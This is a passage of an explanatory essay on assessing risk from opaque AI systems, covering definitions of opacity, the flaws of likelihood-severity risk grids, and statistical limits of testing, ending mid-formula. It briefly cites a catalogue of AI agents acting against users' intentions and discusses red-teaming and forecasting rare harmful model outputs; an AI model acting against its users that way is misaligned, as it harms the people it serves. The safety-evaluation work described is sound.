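# Assessing the risk of AI systems whose behaviour cannot be fully traced

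## What does it mean that an AI system's behaviour cannot be traced?

Risk assessment means working out what harm an activity or technology could do, how probable that harm is and how bad it would be. Its methods developed around things like chemical plants and medicines, and they work best when somebody can explain how the thing being assessed works. With much of today's artificial intelligence (AI), nobody can, at least not in the usual sense. Neither the users of such a system nor the people who built it can follow how an input led to an output. This condition is called opacity, and people often call an opaque system a black box. Developers openly acknowledge the problem. In December 2025, Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the research page of a company that builds some of the most capable language models, stated that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

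### Risk and its parts

The word "risk" has several technical meanings. The international vocabulary standard ISO 31073 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes good effects as well as bad ones. Safety work uses the word more narrowly. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes risk as an assessment of the negative effects of events, estimated from the probability of an event and the extent of its impact. Likelihood is how probable or frequent the harmful event is, and an assessor may express it as a number, a range or a word such as "rare". Severity is how bad the harm would be if the event happened; some sources call it impact or consequence. A hazard is anything that could cause the harm. A wet floor, for example, is a hazard, and the risk depends on how many people cross it and how badly a fall would hurt them.

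A companion standard, ISO 31000, splits risk assessment into three stages. Identification means finding the hazards, the events they could lead to, and the causes and consequences of those events. Analysis means working out the level of each risk, usually from its likelihood and severity. Evaluation means comparing that level with a criterion for acceptable risk. The UK's Health and Safety Executive, for instance, sorts risks into those it will permit only in exceptional circumstances, those it tolerates if the operator keeps them as low as reasonably practicable, and those that normally need no further reduction.

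In an invented case, a hospital receives 200,000 referral letters a year and uses an AI model to sort each one as urgent or routine. The dangerous failure is sorting an urgent letter as routine, because the patient then waits in the wrong queue. Before putting the model into use, the hospital tested it on 3,000 representative letters and found no dangerous failures.

Identification here means working out which urgent letters the model might get wrong, perhaps those about a rare disease or those from a doctor who writes in an odd shorthand. Analysis means estimating how often that happens and what the delay does to the patient, and evaluation means deciding whether the hospital can accept that risk. The likelihood needs to be stated carefully, because two people who agree that a failure is "very unlikely" may be thinking of different quantities, one the failure rate per letter and the other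 the number of failures per year.

### Why there is no specification to read

If the referral model were a list of rules, a clinician could begin by reading it. Some AI systems, which Darius and colleagues call knowledge-based systems, use symbols and rules with clearly defined meanings, and people can generally explain their conclusions. Such a system might contain a rule that any letter about an adult who coughs up blood is urgent. When the system fails, someone can find the rule responsible or see that one is missing.

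A neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, has no such lines. It consists of simple units called neurons, which stand in layers. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function σ:

output = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

The weights determine what the network does, and Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, set out where they come from. The designers first choose an architecture, meaning the number of neurons and the way they connect. This leaves an enormous set of possible networks that differ only in their weights. The designers give the weights some starting values and assemble training examples, which for the hospital would be old letters (x) with the label that a clinician gave each one (y). A loss function L measures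 how far the network's answer lies from the right label. A learning algorithm then changes the weights, over and over, so as to bring down the average loss across all n examples:

(1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Most training algorithms adjust the weights by some form of gradient descent. They calculate which small change to the weights would lower the loss fastest, then make that change. After training, the designers test the network on examples that were not used in training. If it does well, they accept it; otherwise they change the set-up and train again.

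Nobody writes or reads a rule about coughing up blood at any point in this procedure. The designers specify what counts as a mistake in training, and the weights determine what the network does with a given letter. Statisticians call the average above the "empirical risk", an unfortunate name here because it need not reflect how severe the mistakes are. A loss function that scores 1 for any wrong label and 0 for any right one gives a missed cancer the same score as a needlessly early appointment.

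The weights can still be inspected. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes neural networks as "structurally transparent" even though their inner workings elude understanding. Anyone who has the file of weights can repeat the calculation for a particular letter and write down every multiplication, so in a narrow sense the behaviour is fully traceable. But the hospital couldn't tell from that record why the letter went to the routine pile. A person can recognise texture or shape as a feature of an image, whereas the features that a network learns are long strings of numbers with no obvious meaning. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a similar problem. A computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce "a mountain of computer tape", and Weinberg asks how anyone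 would find turbulence or temperature in it.

Randomness in training makes a system's behaviour somewhat harder to trace. Training methods often shuffle the data, as Darius and colleagues point out, so two runs on the same letters can end with different weights. An assessor's findings about one version of a model may therefore not hold for the next.

### Where the opacity comes from

Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the Machine "Thinks"* identifies three sources of opacity: secrecy by companies or states, a lack of technical skill in the people examining the system, and the scale and character of machine learning itself.

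When secrecy is the obstacle, disclosure largely removes it. If the hospital bought its model, the supplier may be withholding the weights, the letters used for training and the results of earlier tests, all of which it could disclose immediately. How much developers do disclose, and to whom, is a separate matter. Disclosure alone achieves little if the hospital lacks skill, because staff who cannot read a file of weights need training or an expert to read it for them.

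Wood and Rebera (2026), building on Burrell, note in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that even experts who could in principle understand a model may fail in practice, because it has too many nodes, weights and connections for anyone to examine in full. Developers may also retrain a model within weeks or months, so a thorough review can be out of date before the reviewers finish it.

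For an assessor, the most important distinction is between information the developer could release and information the developer does not have either. A hospital can usefully press its supplier for disclosures such as training data and test records, but the supplier cannot explain why the system classed a particular letter as routine if it does not know. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, draws a similar distinction based on who lacks knowledge. Opacity is "shallow" when the people a system affects do not know what it does, and standard black-box opacity when the analysts do not know either. It is "deep" when the analysts cannot possibly know what the system might do. A leaflet for patients could end shallow opacity at the hospital even if the supplier's own data scientists still did not understand the system.

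It is harder to say whether anything fits the label "cannot possibly know". Discussions usually start from Humphreys's definitions, which he wrote about computer simulations. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is essentially epistemically opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. A trade secret makes a process opaque in the first sense, to a particular person at a particular time. Humphreys's example of essential opacity is a computation too fast and too complex for any human to follow.

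In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) objects that nobody has said which elements are relevant. If we divide the referral model's work into a few large steps (take in the letter, compute a score, compare the score with a cut-off), anyone can know them all, so the model is not opaque. But if we divide it into single multiplications, it is doubtful that each of them is relevant to anything. Beisbart discusses a repair by Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, who call a process opaque when nobody can survey all the steps of its justification. Surveying the steps in effect means checking by hand that they are correct. This definition fits simulations, where the model's equations supply a standard of correctness. It fits the referral model less well, because hardly anyone worries that the computer multiplied wrongly, and there is no equation for urgency to check the result against.

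Beisbart proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and to understand why its outcomes arise. This is probably the most useful definition for risk assessment, because it lets an assessor call one system more opaque than another and allows for partial progress.

Neural networks add a difficulty that has little to do with the number of steps. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) recounts how Humphreys later extended the idea to them under the name "representational opacity". Part of this opacity is ignorance of how training updates the model. The other part is that the network's learned internal representations may have features that match no familiar concept in human language. If so, slowing the computation down or reading it more patiently would not help much. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*,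 likewise argues that some opacity in machine learning does not come from the observer's limitations.

Wood and Rebera conclude that virtually all machine-learning systems trained on large datasets are opaque both in practice and in principle. Their grounds for "in principle" are mixed, and include undiscovered mathematics or natural laws, layers whose meaning humans cannot fully identify, and systems that rewrite their own programs while running. The unknown mathematics may be discovered later. Whether people can work out what a layer does is at least partly an empirical question, and experiments are under way. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata proposed in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* the working hypothesis that most individual neurons are understandable, even in very large models. Knowing what most neurons respond to would still fall some way short of explaining why a whole network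 gave a particular answer. In December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-standing aim of fully understanding its models' mechanisms. The reasons included pressing needs in current safety work, so the move is only weak evidence that the original aim is unreachable.

Stein and Raidl make a stronger argument for permanence, based on the training process. They distinguish prediction opacity, not knowing what patterns the finished network has encoded, from learning opacity, not understanding how the weights developed during training. Even designers with full access to the training process face learning opacity. Stein and Raidl attribute it to properties that neural-network training shares with complex systems in nature, such as sensitivity to small initial differences. Each update also affects the next, and the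 whole course of training depends on the particular data. Removing these properties would fundamentally change how the networks learn, so some of the opacity may be irreducible.

That conclusion is about how training produced a network. People might one day be able to understand a finished network even if nobody could reconstruct its training, although Stein and Raidl expect that progress on reconstructing the training would help them understand the network. The dispute matters little to a hospital deciding this year whether to use an AI system, because the network is opaque either way, but it matters more to anyone deciding whether to wait for better tools.

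### Transparency, traceability, explainability and interpretability

Writers on opacity use these four terms inconsistently. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) presents a taxonomy that it credits to the computer scientist Zachary Lipton. In this taxonomy, transparency and interpretability fall under explainability, but the chapter adds that its own "explainability" broadly corresponds to Lipton's "interpretability". A note added after publication corrects another mix-up, in which the chapter had presented a paper's definition of interpretability as a definition of explainability.

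Transparency is openness about the system. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey about large language models, calls a system transparent when its developers disclose the model's parameters and let users observe the components around the model, such as filters. The hospital's supplier would be transparent if it published the model's parameters, a description of the training letters and a list of any filters that process a letter before it reaches the model.

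Traceability is the ability to reconstruct how a given output came about, from the data and the model version through to the internal computation. Much of this is record-keeping. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) calls for organisations to keep logs and audit records of retraining, shifts in performance and changes after deployment. If a patient complains about a letter that went into the wrong queue, a hospital with good records can find the scanned page, the version of the model that processed it, the score and the member of staff who saw the result. These records would reveal a bad scan or an outdated model. They don't explain how the network computed the score from the page, and this gap is what people usually mean when they call a system's behaviour untraceable.

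Explainability is the ability to give people a usable account of why a system produced an output. For example, a screen might highlight "weight loss" and "six weeks" as the words that counted most towards "urgent". The account may be only approximate, and a clinician could find it helpful even where it misdescribes the computation.

Interpretability is the study of a model's computation in terms that people can understand. The computation here means the weights and the activations, which are the values that the neurons take for a particular input. A researcher might find a group of neurons that respond to mentions of bleeding, switch them off, and see whether the sorting changes. *Tracing the Data Trail* instead uses the word for a quality that designers typically build into a model so that people can reason about its behaviour without extra tools. A supplier who advertises an "interpretable"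 product could mean either, so the hospital should ask which.

The hospital could have any of the four without the others. It might keep perfect logs of a model whose weights are secret, or download a model that nobody can explain, even though its weights are public.

*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) distinguishes auditability from transparency and explainability. A system is auditable if someone can evaluate it systematically and independently against standards fixed beforehand. Transparency and explanations improve an audit but aren't required for it. The hospital's trial also didn't require looking inside the model, only 3,000 letters, the correct label for each and a count of the mistakes.

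## How does a likelihood-and-impact grid work, and where does it go wrong even for well-understood systems?

Many organisations compare their risks using a risk grid, also called a risk matrix, which is a table with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. The assessor finds the row and column that fit a risk, and the cell where they meet gives its level, usually as a colour. A grid can mislead even when the assessor understands the system perfectly and knows the exact likelihood and severity.

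### Building a grid

Suppose a dairy company wants to compare five things that could go wrong in the coming year. It first chooses three categories for each axis, likelihood and impact. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, a guide for people who manage the safety of military equipment, gives three to eight as the typical number.

The dairy then sets the boundaries between bands. The guide allows bands to be defined in words alone ("remote"), in rough terms such as "once per year on one site", or in numbers. The dairy uses numbers and makes each boundary ten times the one before, because its losses range from a dented van to a burnt-out factory.

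Next it colours the cells. Green means acceptable, yellow means "monitor, and reduce if possible", and red means that the company must act. A natural first attempt looks like this:

| Likelihood in a year | Under £1m | £1m to under £10m | £10m to £100m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | yellow | red | red |
| 1% to under 10% | green | yellow | red |
| Under 1% | green | green | yellow |

Finally the company places its risks in the cells and ranks them by colour.

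| Risk | Likelihood | Cost | Likelihood × cost | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination forces a national recall | 2% | £40m | £800,000 | red |
| Fire destroys the plant | 0.5% | £60m | £300,000 | yellow |
| The cold store fails | 5% | £2m | £100,000 | yellow |
| Delivery vans crash | 60% | £50,000 | £30,000 | yellow |
| A supplier misprints the labels | 3% | £200,000 | £6,000 | green |

The fourth column is the expected loss, the average cost per year if the same year could be repeated many times. A company that trusted its figures enough could rank its risks by expected loss and skip the grid. In practice the figures are usually rough. They come from expert judgement, records of similar systems or detailed modelling, and someone has to produce them before the grid can be used. The likelihood is especially hard to estimate for an opaque system. The colours here put the risks in the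 right order, but the three yellow risks tie even though the largest has ten times the expected loss of the smallest.

### When the colours agree with the numbers

The best-known analysis of these grids, Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), examines how reliably the colours match the size of a risk, R = p × s, where p is likelihood and s is severity. Colour and R cannot fully agree. Risks of equal size lie on a downward-sloping curve, s = R/p, but the cells have horizontal and vertical edges, so the curve cuts through cells and some risks of equal size end up in different ones.

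Cox therefore sets three less demanding conditions. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a 2009 blog post, explains them and sketches the proofs.

Weak consistency requires every risk in a red cell to be larger than every risk in a green cell:

p₁ × s₁ > p₂ × s₂ for every red (p₁, s₁) and every green (p₂, s₂)

Weak consistency sets no condition on yellow cells, but it rules out a red cell that shares an edge with a green one, because a curve of equal risk would cross that edge and leave some green points with a higher risk than some red ones. It also rules out red anywhere in the left column or the bottom row, where the bands start at zero. If the dairy coloured its top-left cell red because van crashes happen so often, "red" would include a 10% chance of losing £1. A grid that satisfies weak consistency therefore needs at least three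 colours.

Betweenness requires that a small increase in both likelihood and severity not move a risk straight from green to red. More exactly, any straight line from a green point (p₁, s₁) to a red point (p₂, s₂), with p₂ > p₁ and s₂ > s₁, must pass through at least one cell that is neither green nor red. The dairy's grid fails this test. A 9% chance of losing £900,000 is green and an 11% chance of losing £1.1 million is red, and the line between them passes directly from one cell to the other through the corner where they touch.

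Consistent colouring requires risks of equal size to have the same colour, as far as a grid allows. Cox enforces this only for red and green, the extreme colours. A value of R is red if its curve s = R/p passes through red cells and no green ones, and green if the curve passes through green cells and no red ones. A cell that contains red values but no green ones must be red, and a cell that contains green values but no red ones must be green. A cell may be yellow only if it contains some risks larger than some red ones and others smaller than some green ones, or if it lies between a red cell and a green cell.

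Together the conditions require the whole left column and bottom row to be green, and allow no red in the second column or second row. With three colours, a three-by-three grid can therefore have only one red cell, at the top right, and a four-by-four grid has a block of four red cells there. The remaining cells are yellow. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, gives these as the only consistent colourings for evenly spaced bands, and says a five-by-five grid has two. The dairy's bands are not evenly spaced, but the three-by-three colouring also works there, because every red risk has an expected loss of at least £1 million and every green risk has an expected loss below that.

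Repainting the dairy's grid drops the recall to yellow and the fire to green, along with the van crashes. Awkwardly, the fire (£300,000) now ranks below the cold store (£100,000). The conditions permit this because weak consistency applies only to comparisons between red and green.

A manager might also reasonably refuse to mark as green a fire that could close the company. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, argues that likelihood and severity leave out how much the decision-maker wants to avoid each outcome. Multiplying them gives a sure loss of £1 million the same score as a 1% chance of losing £100 million, though a firm that could survive only the smaller loss would not treat the two as equal. Some departures from Cox's colouring may therefore be deliberate, but others look like mistakes. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*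 (2014), an article in an oil-industry journal, summarises a review by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel of 30 oil and gas papers that recommended grids and showed one in use. Most of those papers had coloured their grids illogically, for example with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

### Range compression and reversed ranking

The dairy's middle cell covers likelihoods of 1–10% and losses of £1–10 million. It includes both a 1% chance of losing £1 million, an expected loss of £10,000, and a 9% chance of losing £9 million, an expected loss of £810,000. The second expected loss is 81 times the first, but both risks get the same rating. Cox calls this range compression. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts it as a property of the tool, noting that with tenfold bands the risk varies by a factor of 100 within a single cell. The problem is worse when the top band has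 no upper limit. JPT describes a top band that starts at $20 million, so a loss of $50 billion, roughly the scale of BP's losses from the Macondo blowout, would get the same severity score as a loss of $20 million.

Compression is one reason grids can rank so few pairs of risks. Cox found that typical grids can "correctly and unambiguously compare" only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. A rough calculation for the dairy's repainted grid shows how the figure gets so low. Two risks of the same colour tie, and yellow overlaps with both red and green, so the colours can be used to rank two risks only when one is red and the other green. If risks fell evenly across the nine cells, one in nine would be red and five in nine green. The chance of drawing one of each would be 2 × 1/9 × 5/9, or about 12%.

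A grid can also put risks in the wrong order systematically. Let likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, and split both axes at 0.5. A risk in the lower half on both axes is low, a risk in the upper half on both is high, and anything else is medium. Suppose that the worse an event is, the rarer it is, so that every risk lies on the line

p = 0.75 − s

The size of a risk is then

R = s × (0.75 − s)

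R is highest, at about 0.141, when s = 0.375, and falls equally on both sides. A risk on the line is rated low when p and s are both under 0.5, which means s is between 0.25 and 0.5. R is 0.125 at those two endpoints and higher everywhere between them. Risks rated medium have s at or below 0.25, or at or above 0.5, where R is at most 0.125. No risk on the line is rated high, because p and s would have to add up to at least 1. So every risk rated medium is smaller than every risk rated low.

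A manager who tossed a coin to choose between a risk rated medium and one rated low would pick the larger risk half the time, but one who followed the grid would never pick it. This is what Cox means by "worse than useless". Any total between 0.5 and 1, not just 0.75, gives the same result.

How much this matters depends on how often severe events are the rarer ones. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, expect that they usually are, because organisations have already worked to make their worst hazards rare. They tested the problem on twelve infections that blood transfusions can carry, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81). Range compression was clear, with a thousandfold spread in risk inside the low category. Reversed ranking did not appear among the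 twelve infections, but it did appear when they fitted a curve to the data and generated four extra points. The grid rated two of these points medium, although their calculated risk was far smaller than that of a virus it rated low. This confirms that reversal can happen with realistic numbers, but it is fairly weak evidence that it often does.

### Scores, categories and words

Many organisations number their categories and multiply the numbers. Krisper, who lists 24 problems with grids, objects that the numbers are only labels for an order, like places in a race. Nobody would try to multiply "high" by "moderate", but 3 × 2 looks like a calculation. In one of Krisper's examples, a car leaks half a litre of oil every week and a plane leaks 100 litres every six months. On four-point scales the car gets 2 for impact and 3 for frequency, a score of 6, and the plane gets 4 and 1, a score of 4.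 Yet the plane leaks 200 litres a year. (Krisper puts the car at about 100 litres, but half a litre a week comes to 26, so the reversal is worse than the paper claims.)

The direction of the numbering can change the ranking too. Of the 30 oil and gas papers, JPT reports, 25 gave the worst category the highest number and five gave it the lowest. On a five-point scale where 5 is worst, a risk with likelihood 1 and severity 5 scores 5, and a risk with likelihood 2 and severity 3 scores 6, so the second ranks as more urgent. If 1 is worst instead, the same two risks score 5 × 1 = 5 and 4 × 3 = 12. A lower score now means a more serious risk, so the first ranks as more urgent. Thomas and his co-authors also varied the width of the categories and found that a small change could reorder the risks considerably.

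Putting an estimate into a category also hides how uncertain it was. An assessor who thinks the likelihood is between 0.5% and 20% has to choose a single band, which may be the same 1–10% band used by an assessor who is sure it is 4%. Krisper recommends carrying ranges or full probability distributions through the calculation. Krisper, whose research group was developing a tool that does this, concedes that numerical methods share some of the grid's problems. They can also omit an important factor, and years may pass before anyone learns whether an estimate was right.

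A risk's rating also depends on how the assessor divides up the risks. On the dairy's repainted grid, a 12% chance of a £12 million contamination incident is red. If the company lists it as three risks, one for each milk supplier at 4%, all three are yellow. The UK Ministry of Defence calls this "accident splitting". It also warns that experts who know the grid may, consciously or not, choose estimates that keep a risk below the level at which senior managers take an interest.

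Grids whose categories are only words have a further problem, because people interpret the words so differently. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assigns a probability range to each of its likelihood terms. "Very likely", for example, means more than 90%. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey in which Budescu and colleagues asked members of the public what probability each of eight sentences from the panel's reports conveyed. They collected almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Only 26% of the estimates from Australian and British respondents fell within the official ranges.

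In medicine the gap can be far larger. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies and found that the average interpretation of "rare" ranged from 7% to 21%, depending on the study. European guidelines on drug side effects define "rare" as 0.01% to 0.1%.

These were mostly lay readers, and people who fill in grids professionally may do better. A printed conversion table is probably not enough to fix the problem, though. According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, giving people the table reduced the inconsistency only slightly. Printing the range beside the word every time, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", helped substantially in the Budescu survey.

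### The case for using grids anyway

Most critics do not call for abolishing grids, though Krisper would avoid them altogether. Cox concludes that people should use them "with caution, and only with careful explanations of embedded judgments". Vatanpour and colleagues want grids to inform decisions but not determine them. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends using a grid early in a project as a rough check of which issues need closer study, and advises against relying on it alone for complex or high-consequence issues.

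Julian Talbot, a security risk practitioner who also helped to build software for making grids, gives the fullest defence of them. In *What's right with risk matrices?*, Talbot (2017) argues that grids are quick, keep a workshop on track, focus managers on the main risks and prompt a discussion that is sometimes more useful than the rating. In *Yet another article about risk matrices* (Talbot, 2023), he addresses each of Cox's four objections.

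Talbot responds to the criticism about poor resolution that a long register usually reduces to 30 to 50 risks, and that the order of the third and fourth risks hardly matters if both will get attention. This is a good answer for screening, but it fails if the grid leaves a large risk off the list, as the dairy's repainted grid might do with the fire.

Cox also objects that nobody can allocate resources well from the categories alone. Talbot agrees, but says the grid was never meant for that, because under ISO 31000 organisations choose what to do after a separate evaluation. That answers the objection for organisations that work this way, but many apparently decide by colour instead. JPT reports that most companies have a policy that requires them to reduce every risk in the red area.

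Talbot responds to the criticism that different people rate the same risk differently by calling for better definitions. A risk statement should name the source, the event, the asset and the consequence. "Compromise of sensitive information" could mean an industrial spy or a briefcase stolen from a car, and assessors will rate it differently until someone specifies which is meant. Clear definitions and numerical bands together probably remove much of the ambiguity, but it is still difficult to choose one severity for an event that could have several outcomes.

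Talbot's defence does not answer the objection that the grid can reverse the ranking of risks. Talbot says that risks whose likelihood falls as their severity rises are a challenge for every method. Such risks are hard to estimate, but the two-by-two grid also reverses their order, which multiplying likelihood by severity does not do. The same article explains why entries cluster in the middle of real grids: organisations have already dealt with risks that are both likely and severe, or have failed because of them, and they do not record risks that are unlikely and trivial. If that is right, the risks left on a register run roughly from frequent and minor to rare and severe, which is the pattern that makes reversal likely.

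There is little direct evidence of the benefits. Thomas and his co-authors found no published study showing that grids improve decisions, and Talbot points out that hardly anyone has studied benefits such as better discussion. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (2021), Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues tested how well grids communicate in two online experiments with 2,699 people in total. Grids did not always work better than plain text. A leaflet on this research from Cambridge's Winton Centre reports that members of the public who used one common design got only 7 of 18 comparisons right. People also preferred to spend effort on moving a risk across a colour boundary, and highly numerate people were the most likely to do this.

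Better design can remove some of the faults. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, rebuilt the grid for weather warnings. Every band has a numerical boundary, and the left column and bottom row always have the lowest warning level, in line with Cox's theorem. The severity categories are nested. For heavy rain in Sydney, they are more than 100, 150 and 200 millimetres in a day. The forecaster chooses a cell for each category by giving its likelihood, and the warning issued is the highest level among those cells.

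Nesting prevents a kind of accident splitting. If the categories were separate and the warning threshold were 10%, a forecast of 9% each for moderate, severe and extreme rain would trigger no warning, but a forecast of 11% for moderate rain alone would. The chance of at least moderate rain is 27% in the first case and 11% in the second.

Taggart and Wilke also provide a way to score each completed grid against the rain that fell, so a weather service can find out which forecasters or systems perform best. This works because the service forecasts every day and soon learns the outcome. The dairy can't check its 0.5% for the fire this way, because even if the figure is right, the plant will probably not burn down in the next hundred years.

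## Why is likelihood so hard to estimate for an opaque model?

The dairy had evidence for its 0.5% estimate for the fire. Insurers keep records of fires in food plants, an engineer can inspect the building and work out how a fire would start, and the company can test its alarms. Assessors estimate most likelihoods by counting past failures, reasoning from how the thing works, or testing it. Opacity makes records harder to use and prevents most reasoning from how the thing works, so assessors of an AI model have to rely on testing far more than usual.

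### Records, mechanisms and tests

Estimating the likelihood of failure requires knowing how often things went right as well as how often they went wrong. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) acted clearly against the user's intention. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of times agents ran without trouble and the number of incidents that went unreported.

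A track record is also useful evidence only if the earlier systems were similar to the new one. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. Opacity makes similarity even harder to judge. An engineer can usually see which differences between two bridges matter, but nobody can do this by comparing the weights of two neural networks. Even if similarity could be established, a good track record would prove less than people expect. If a development method has produced n successful products out of n, and the assessor knew nothing about the method beforehand, the probability that the next product succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes, that is 6/7, or about 86%.

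Reasoning from mechanism works well for a system of pumps, because an engineer can look up how often each part fails and combine the figures. A beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold five, so engineers can build in a safety margin too. Littlewood and Strigini explain why both methods are hard to apply even to ordinary software. Software fails when particular combinations of events trigger design faults, and it often has no equivalent of load for which a designer could leave a margin. The referral model is harder still to assess, because it has no labelled part that detects mentions of bleeding, and so no failure rate for that part that anyone could look up.

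A system can be tested without knowing how it works, but an engineer who knows the mechanism can pick a few tests that cover all the important cases. The hospital doesn't know the mechanism, so it can only take a sample of letters and hope that the sample is large enough.

### The rule of three

The hospital's 3,000 letters produced no dangerous failures. Let p be the chance that the model makes a dangerous failure on a randomly chosen letter. If the letters are independent, the chance that n of them all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the more surprising a clean result would be. By convention, statisticians look for the value of p at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

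(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after n tests without a failure. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing controllers that learn by trial and error, gives the more general form 1 − δ^(1/n), where 1 − δ is the confidence level. For example, about 45 runs without a failure are enough to show at 90% confidence that a controller fails less than 5% of the time.

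For the hospital, 3/3,000 is one letter in a thousand. It receives 200,000 letters a year, so a test with no failures is compatible with anything from no dangerous failures a year to about 200. On a grid with tenfold bands, that range could cover "less than one a year", "one to ten", "ten to a hundred" and "over a hundred". A single failure in the test would have raised the upper bound to roughly 320 a year.

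To bring the bound down to one failure a year, the hospital would need 600,000 test letters without a failure, or three years' post, and a clinician would have to label every one. Testing only urgent letters would be more efficient, because dangerous failures can occur only on those. If one letter in ten is urgent, the test contained only about 300 that could have revealed the problem. A test on 3,000 urgent letters with no failures would lower the bound to about 20 failures a year.

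The bound is not a forecast, and a manager may want one. Littlewood and Strigini supply it with Bayesian statistics, which combine what an assessor believed beforehand with what the test showed. For an assessor with no prior knowledge, the probability that a system runs for a further time t without failing, after t₀ without a failure, is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

So the assessor should give even odds that the system lasts as long again. For the hospital, that means even odds on the next 3,000 letters, which arrive in five or six days. The probability of a whole year without a dangerous failure is 3,000/203,000, or about 1.5%. This estimate is pessimistic because "no prior knowledge" here means treating every failure rate as equally plausible at the outset. An assessor with good reasons for optimism would get a better figure, but that figure would depend heavily on the optimism.

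### The limits of testing from outside

Aviation has an extreme version of this problem. Littlewood and Strigini cite the requirement that catastrophic failure conditions in civil airliners occur less than once in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

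In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to check a similar requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour flight. A system that good fails about once in ten billion hours. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies. Testing would still take too long if programmers corrected faults as they appeared. Butler and Finelli used data from a program that became steadily more reliable as its bugs were removed. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

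They allow an exception for a system that receives inputs rarely but that testers can run quickly. If a system handled one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. The referral model is closer to this case than to a flight computer, because it receives a letter every two or three minutes and could probably process years of old letters in a short time. Somebody still has to know the right answer for each letter, though. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisit their argument after 20 years and note that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, so the doubt is now whether the test set-up and its source of correct answers are trustworthy. If clinicians mislabel one letter in 500, the hospital cannot use their labels to show that the model fails less than once in a thousand.

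They also reject the idea, which other writers had attributed to them, that testing cannot show a failure rate below some fixed figure, such as one in 10,000 uses. The lowest failure rate an assessor can claim depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required.

Few AI systems need to be as reliable as a flight computer on each use, but the most popular ones are used so often that even very rare failures matter. If each use independently has a probability p of failing, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a chatbot that answers a billion queries a day and fails on average once in a billion, the chance of a failure on a given day is about 63%. A test of 100,000 queries would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing it. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) therefore expect that events nobody saw during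 development will become prominent once the public uses a model.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves a version of this for red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. For any limit on the number of trials, there is a threshold harm rate below which a clean result is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. The theorem applies separately to each way of scoring the answers, so testers can also count borderline answers, which are more common and may bring the measured rate above the threshold. The hospital could likewise count urgent letters that scored just above the cut-off. This would help if serious failures are extreme versions of near misses, but a letter about a rare disease might score far below the cut-off even if there had been no near misses.

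### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) develops the idea of near misses into a forecasting method. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal 999 times and dangerous instructions once. The paper defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour. A test that records only whether each answer was bad discards this information.

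The method takes a small set of queries, estimates the elicitation probability p of each, and converts it to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

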